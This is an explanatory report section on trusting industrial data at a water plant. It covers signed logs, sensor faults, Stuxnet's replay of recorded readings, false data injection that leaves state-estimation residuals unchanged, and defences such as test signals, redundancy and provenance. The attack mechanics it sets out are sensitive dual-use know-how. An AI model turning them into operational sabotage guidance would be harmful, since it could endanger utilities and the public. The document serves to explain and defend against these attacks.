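One objection to signed logs is that they make the operator easy to blame. Her approval is the clearest entry, with a name, a time and a value, while the scaling error and the purchased records are harder to find in older files. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The IEC standard can add to this imbalance because, below security level 4, its non-repudiation requirement covers only people.

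A good log can protect her. The stored screen shows that she saw a cloudiness of 4, and without it the company could claim that she ignored clear water. But the company controls the log, so she or her union needs a right to see it.

The directive also gives the operator some protection. A third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, so the supplier cannot pay the customer less by citing the operator's approval. The directive does not protect her from dismissal or from prosecution under national law.

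The objection is convincing when the log records little besides her approval. It is much less convincing if the integrator has signed the settings, the supplier has signed the release and the data engineer has signed the training set, because an investigator can then trace the error to its source.

An approval is also weak evidence of judgement if operators never refuse. If they approved all 600 requests last year, either every request was sound or nobody checked. The plant can find out which by occasionally showing operators a deliberately wrong request that the gateway will block even if they approve it. If they reject only 5 of 50 such tests, the plant has no good reason to hold one of them responsible for approving a real request that was wrong.

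## What verified data can and cannot show about its truth

In the overdose dispute, the PLC's signed readings settled that it had recorded a cloudiness of 2, but not that the water's true cloudiness was 2. It is tempting to skip the second question and argue as follows:

1. Nobody has changed the readings since the PLC signed them.
2. The PLC is the device its certificate names.
3. The readings are therefore fit to train a model or to act on.

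Juels and Koushanfar use a loan example to argue that a lender can trust a model's decision because an authenticated pipeline runs from the applicant's bank to the model's output. That is reasonable for a bank statement, because the bank's ledger largely determines the customer's balance. But a PLC's record does not determine the concentration in the water it monitors, and a fouled probe can make it record the wrong value.

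The NSA similarly warns that content credentials, the signed records of a file's origin and edits, give context but cannot by themselves show whether the content is true. Concluding that authentic readings are trustworthy requires four more premises.

| Missing premise | How it can fail at the water plant |
|---|---|
| The sensor measured correctly | A film of bacteria grows over the chlorine probe |
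| The source was honest | An intruder reprograms the PLC, or an operator invents a value |
| The labels are right | The maintenance records give the wrong date for a pump failure |
| The data represent the conditions in which the model will work | The plant switches from river water to a reservoir |

### How many errors signature checks leave

Suppose, for illustration, that 150 of every 10,000 readings from the plant are wrong when they leave the sensor, and someone alters another 50 later. Perfect signature checks reject the 50 altered readings and accept the other 9,950, including the 150 that were wrong from the start. About 1.5% of the accepted readings are therefore still wrong, or roughly 467,000 in a monthly file of 31 million.

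The signature checks have removed 50 of the 200 errors. If cleaning the probes more often halved the sensor errors, it would remove 75. But the number of errors is a poor measure of harm. An attacker chooses which readings to alter and in which direction, as in the gradual poisoning attacks, so 50 altered readings could easily do more damage than 150 accidental errors.

Accidents are probably more common. In Control Design's *AI introduces cybersecurity questions in industrial controls* (2025), Thomas Kuckhoff of the automation supplier Omron attributes most problems with industrial data to causes such as dirty sensors, damaged cables and incorrect replacements. His claim is plausible, but he gives no figures, and his company sells equipment that collects such data.

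### Sensors that fail or that someone deceives

A control loop can hide a slow sensor fault. Suppose a film makes the chlorine probe lose 1% of its sensitivity each week. After seven weeks, it shows 93% of the true value. The PLC keeps adjusting the pump until the probe shows 0.82, so the historian records a steady 0.82 while the water actually holds 0.82 / 0.93 = 0.88. The only trace of the fault is in the pump's records, which show the plant using slightly more chlorine each week for the same reading. A model trained on these weeks overestimates how much chlorine the water needs.

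Someone could also deliberately cause a false reading without touching any digital equipment. If an intruder puts the probe in a bucket of water containing 0.82 milligrams of chlorine per litre, the PLC will sign every reading from the bucket.

Phasor measurement units in power grids record voltage and current 30 to 60 times a second and use GPS time to compare distant points on the grid. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent false GPS signals to the antenna of a unit's clock. Timing errors of microseconds were enough to exceed the limit on phase error in the applicable standards. In a 60-hertz grid, a clock that is 27 microseconds off shifts the measured angle by 0.000027 × 60 × 360 ≈ 0.6 degrees. Such errors give operators a false picture of the grid and can lead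 to unnecessary control actions. The false signal arrives before the unit computes its measurement, so a digital signature on the result would still be valid.

### Stuxnet and other attacks inside the source

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, falsified readings inside the controllers. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructs two different attacks from its code. The earlier attack raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges:

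1. The malicious code placed itself between the controller's normal program and its connections to the sensors and valves.
2. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values.
3. It replayed them in a loop for as long as the attack lasted. The normal program, the operators' screens and the software alarms all received the old values.
4. It closed valves so that gas could flow in but not out.

Separate pressure controllers should have opened exhaust valves. Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that the code changed their sensors' calibration so that any pressure registered as normal.

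If the Natanz controllers had signed their readings, they would have signed the replayed ones too. Requiring signed software might not have kept the malware out either, because a later version used stolen certificates to pass as legitimate driver software.

That version changed the speed of the centrifuges and suspended the controller's normal program, so the stored speed values stopped updating. A screen that displayed them would have shown a normal, constant speed while the rotors went from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600, or in another run down to 120. The malware did not replay any readings, although many accounts say it did. Hearing would have been a check that the malware did not control, and Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

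The extent of the damage Stuxnet did is unclear. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They considered Stuxnet a possible cause. Langner notes that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

A simple comparison of new readings with earlier ones can detect an exact replay. Suppose the last digit of a pressure reading varies at random among four values, and the controller takes one reading a second. The chance that 21 readings in a row exactly match the previous 21 is then at most 1 in 4<sup>21</sup>, or about 1 in 4 trillion. An attacker who knows about this check can evade it by adding small random changes to each replay.

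Malware can also corrupt calculations. In April 2026, SecurityWeek reported on fast16, which introduced small, systematic errors into the results of engineering and physics software. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's physics sabotage engine* (2026) describes the malware as 20 years old and quotes its discoverers as saying that it changed the software's code in memory. Plants sometimes train models on simulated data because they cannot safely cause an overdose or a burst pipe to measure one. If malware like fast16 falsified the simulation, an engineer could sign the wrong results in good faith, and the hash of the simulation program on disk might still be correct.

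### False entries, late labels and changed conditions

People who are authorised to keep records can falsify them. In May 2000, contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, killed seven people and made more than 2,300 ill. A public inquiry found that the town's operators had for years failed to take daily chlorine measurements and had entered invented values in the official records, typically 0.5 or 0.75 milligrams per litre. Personal signatures would have tied each entry to an operator, which might have deterred them, but the false entries would have passed every signature check. Examining the recorded values would have been more useful, because real chlorine levels rarely alternate between two values for months.

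Labels can be wrong even when everyone is honest. Suppose a pump fails on 1 June, but the work order is dated 10 June because the engineer was on leave. A program that labels the 30 days before each failure as "about to fail" will then mark 2 to 10 May as healthy, although the pump was within 30 days of failing, and 1 to 9 June as "about to fail", although the pump had already stopped. These 18 days are mislabelled even though the engineer's signature on the work order is valid.

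Data can also be correct but unsuitable. If the plant switches from river water to a reservoir in August, every reading from July remains true, but the dose that suited cloudy river water may be too high for the clearer reservoir. NSA calls such changes data drift and advises plants to distinguish them from poisoning. It considers gradual changes more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack.

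The speed of a change is a poor guide to its cause in industrial data. An attacker who adds 2 centimetres a month to a level reading causes a slow change, while the new water source causes an abrupt one. NSA's own examples of drift include a switch from miles to kilometres in the data pipeline, which would also be abrupt. An engineer needs to find out what physically changed.

### What Biba and Clark and Wilson left to people

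Two classic models of integrity in computer security treat the validity of data as separate from integrity. Kenneth Biba's 1970s model gives every program and data item an integrity level. A program may not read data from a lower level or write data to a higher one. At the water plant, the PLC's readings might have a high level and the contractor's records from "a comparable site" a low one. A high-level training program could not read the contractor's records, so those records could not influence the dosing model.

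In one variant of the model, a program may read low-level data, but its level then drops to that of the data. A plant could use this rule to allow training on the contractor's records while requiring an operator to approve every request from the trained model.

Biba's rules stop less reliable data from contaminating more reliable data, but they assume that someone outside the system has already judged how reliable each component is. If the chlorine probe has a high integrity level and a film grows over it, that level stays high until a person lowers it.

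David Clark and David Wilson based their 1987 model on accounting. Under it, only certified procedures may change protected data, and separate verification procedures test whether the data are in a valid state. The computer can enforce rules about who runs which procedure, but people have to certify that each procedure is correct. Data from outside, which would include every sensor reading, remain unprotected unless a certified procedure accepts them.

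Clark and Wilson distinguished internal consistency from external consistency, the match between a record and the real thing it describes. A warehouse's accounts can add up while half the stock is missing. Computers usually can't check external consistency on their own, so companies divide tasks among several people and count the stock. Similarly, a water plant can check its readings against an independent measurement of the water.

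### Calibration, redundant sensors and test signals

To calibrate the chlorine probe, a technician places it in a solution of known concentration. If the concentration is 1.00 milligram per litre and the probe shows 0.93, the probe is reading 7% too low. The calibration is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of comparisons, with the uncertainty of each step stated, links the solution to a recognised measurement standard. If the solution's concentration is uncertain by 3%, the technician cannot confirm a 2% error in the probe.

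She should write down the 0.93 before she adjusts anything, because it is the best evidence of how wrong the earlier readings were. Calibration settings need the same protection as other data. If Langner's assumption about Stuxnet's pressure sensors is right, the attackers falsified the readings just by changing those settings.

Between calibrations, the plant can compare several sensors. Suppose it installs three chlorine probes, each wrong 1.5% of the time, and uses the middle value. If the faults are independent, at least two probes are wrong at once only 0.07% of the time. But if one fault in ten affects all three probes, perhaps because the same film grows on them, the rate is at least 0.15%, and most of the remaining errors come from shared causes.

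Redundant sensors can outvote a correct one when they fail in the same way. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in similar positions. The flight computers disregarded the third sensor, which was working, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent. A plant can reduce this risk by choosing sensors that use different measuring methods and cleaning them on different days.

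A plant can test whether readings are live by making small random changes to the process and checking whether the sensors respond. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed such a test signal in 2009 as a defence against replay attacks like Stuxnet's. For example, every ten minutes the PLC could raise or lower the chlorine dose by 0.02 milligrams per litre, in a secret random order. In a simplified plant, the chlorine at the outlet would rise or fall by the same amount. Old readings replayed in a loop would not follow these changes.

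The pattern takes time to detect because ordinary variation partly hides it. If the outlet reading normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average response after *N* changes is uncertain by 0.05/√*N*. The engineer sets the alarm threshold at 0.01, halfway between a full response and none. She needs about 96 changes, or 16 hours, to reduce the risks of a false alarm and a missed replay to one in 40 each. A test signal half as large would disturb the water less, but the check would take four times as long, or 64 hours.

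An attacker inside the PLC could defeat the check, because he would see each random change as the PLC made it and could add the expected response to his false readings. To prevent this, a separate computer would have to generate the signal and read its own sensor. The test is also poor at detecting a fouled probe, because a probe that reads 7% too low still responds to changes in the dose.

### What data quality standards measure

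The ISO/IEC 5259 series, published in 2024 and 2025, covers data quality for analytics and machine learning. Its second part defines measures for properties such as completeness, accuracy and representativeness. Completeness is easy to measure automatically. If 85,000 of the day's 86,400 chlorine readings arrive, completeness is 98.4%.

Measuring accuracy requires something to compare the readings with. Suppose the plant takes 60 water samples to a laboratory, and the probe's readings agree with 57 of the results to within 0.05. That is an accuracy of 95%, but with so few samples the true figure could easily be anywhere from 86% to 98%. To judge whether the data are representative, someone has to decide which conditions matter. A training set from May to September might be complete and accurate but contain no readings from cold water. The standards can help a plant ask for these figures,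 but its engineers still have to decide what is good enough for a dosing model.

### Balance equations and false data injection

Physical laws provide another check, since water that enters a pipe has to leave it somewhere. Suppose a water main carries 100 litres a second and splits into branch A, which carries 60, and branch B, which carries 40. If someone changes the meter reading on branch B to 50, the branches add up to 110 and the mismatch of 10 triggers an alarm. But if the attacker also changes the reading on the main to 110, the readings balance and no alarm is triggered.

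Power grids have the same weakness on a much larger scale. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analysed the check that grid operators use. Let *z* be the list of all meter readings and *x* the unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid. In a simplified linear model,

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where the matrix *H* describes the layout of the grid and *e* stands for ordinary measurement errors. There are usually more readings than unknowns. The control centre computes the estimate *x̂* that fits the readings best, and raises an alarm if the overall mismatch, the length of *z* − *Hx̂*, exceeds a threshold.

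An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by *c* adds *Hc* to the readings. The new estimate is *x̂* + *c*, and the mismatch is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

exactly as before. In the water main, a false increase of 10 in branch B requires 10 more on the main as well, which is what the attacker added.

Liu, Ning and Reiter tested this in simulations of five standard test grids. An attacker who didn't mind which part of the estimate was wrong needed only four well-chosen meters in every grid. An attacker who wanted to change one quantity by a chosen amount and leave the rest alone typically needed about ten, even in the largest grid, which had 1,122 meters. An attacker with randomly chosen meters needed 30% to 70% of them for a reasonable chance of success. The attacker also has to know the current layout of the grid, which changes often, and reach meters in guarded places.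 An experienced operator might still notice that something was wrong.

Authentication can help here if the plant also protects the sensors. If the attacker cannot falsify the meters on the main and on branch A, any false value for branch B upsets the balance. In general, the protected readings must be enough to calculate the whole state on their own. The attacker's *Hc* must be zero on every protected meter, and if those meters determine the whole state, this is possible only when *c* is zero. The largest test grid has about 300 unknowns, so its operator would have to protect at least about 300 of the 1,122 meters. Plants should therefore choose which sensors to protect first partly by which combinations determine all the values in the balance equations.

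#### What later research has found

Real grids follow nonlinear equations, which makes the attack harder. El Mrabet and Ranganathan explain that false data designed with the linear model are more likely to trigger an alarm in the nonlinear one. An undetectable attack still exists, however, and *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) gives it as *a* = *h*(*ŝ* + *c*) − *h*(*ŝ*), where *h* is the nonlinear counterpart of *H* and *ŝ* is the estimated state. A moving-target defence changes properties of the grid so that the attacker's knowledge of *h* becomes outdated.

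An attacker may not need to know the grid's layout in detail. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that a check on the size of the mismatch between measured and estimated values cannot reliably detect false readings that lie close enough to a physically possible state, however the attacker produced them. The paper's method creates such readings from historical measurements and the general form of the power equations. Xiao and Weng note that utilities increasingly process such measurements on outside platforms, where they could leak. A plant has a reason to keep its training data confidential as well as unaltered, because a stolen archive helps an attacker create believable false readings.

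Forged readings can also fit the physics more closely than genuine readings do. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) studies attacks in which a neural network trained on old measurements generates false ones. Such a network learns to predict the average reading for each situation but cannot predict each meter's random error, so its output can contain less random variation than genuine readings.

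The usual check misses forged readings that fit too closely because it tests only for a large mismatch. Suppose a system has 20 more readings than unknowns. For genuine readings, the sum of the squared mismatches, in units of the meters' normal errors, then averages 20. A standard test with a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm when the sum is above 31.4. Forged readings with half the normal random error average only 5, so they pass. A two-sided test with the same false alarm rate raises an alarm below 9.6 or above 34.2, and would catch nearly all of them.

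In simulations of grids with 14 and 118 nodes, the two-sided test of Liu, Wu and Liu detected three such attacks up to 99% of the time, while the standard test detected them at most 5% of the time, at a comparable rate of false alarms. The new test adds almost no computation, because the control centre already computes the mismatch. However, the researchers did not test it against attackers who adapt to it, and adding realistic random errors to the forged readings seems an obvious way to adapt. The test also does not address attacks that add *Hc* to genuine readings, because those readings keep their natural random errors.

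### What provenance makes possible

Suppose that on 20 December a technician finds that the outlet probe reads 0.93 in the 1.00 solution. The probe was accurate when it was last calibrated, on 1 November. About 4.2 million chlorine readings from those 49 days are now suspect, even though they all have valid signatures.

The valid signatures still help the engineer because they show that nobody altered the readings after the PLC signed them. She can concentrate on the probe, its cable and the PLC instead of searching the network for an intruder. If the signatures had failed, she would have started with the historian. NSA recommends provenance records partly because they help identify the source of maliciously modified data, and they are just as useful for tracing a fault.

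The provenance records and action logs then let her work forwards from the probe:

1. She follows the records from the probe's readings since 1 November to every training set and model that used them. So far the plant has retrained once, on November's readings.
2. She lists the dosing requests that relied on the false readings, so that the plant can check whether customers received too much chlorine.
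3. She checks the plant's other probes of the same type and age.
4. She removes the suspect readings, retrains the model from the last unaffected version and compares the two models on laboratory samples.

The plant can run October's model in the meantime, if it still suits the winter conditions. Comparing the old and new models also shows whether the fault affected the model. If their dose requests are nearly the same, the false readings did the model little harm, though they may still have caused the PLC to act wrongly.

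If the only cold weeks of the year fell in those 49 days, removing the data will leave the retrained model with no recent examples of cold water. The engineer could instead correct the readings by assuming that the probe lost 1% of its sensitivity each week. But the film may have grown mostly in the last few days, and one calibration result cannot show which happened. Signed laboratory results from November could show whether the probe had drifted by then. If the laboratory measured 0.85 on a day when the probe showed 0.82, the probe was already reading about 4% too low.

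Such results are useful only if nobody has edited them to match the probe's readings. They therefore need integrity and authentication too, preferably with the laboratory holding its own signing key. Without provenance, the engineer would know that the probe was wrong but not which models were trained on its readings, and might have to discard every model trained since 1 November.
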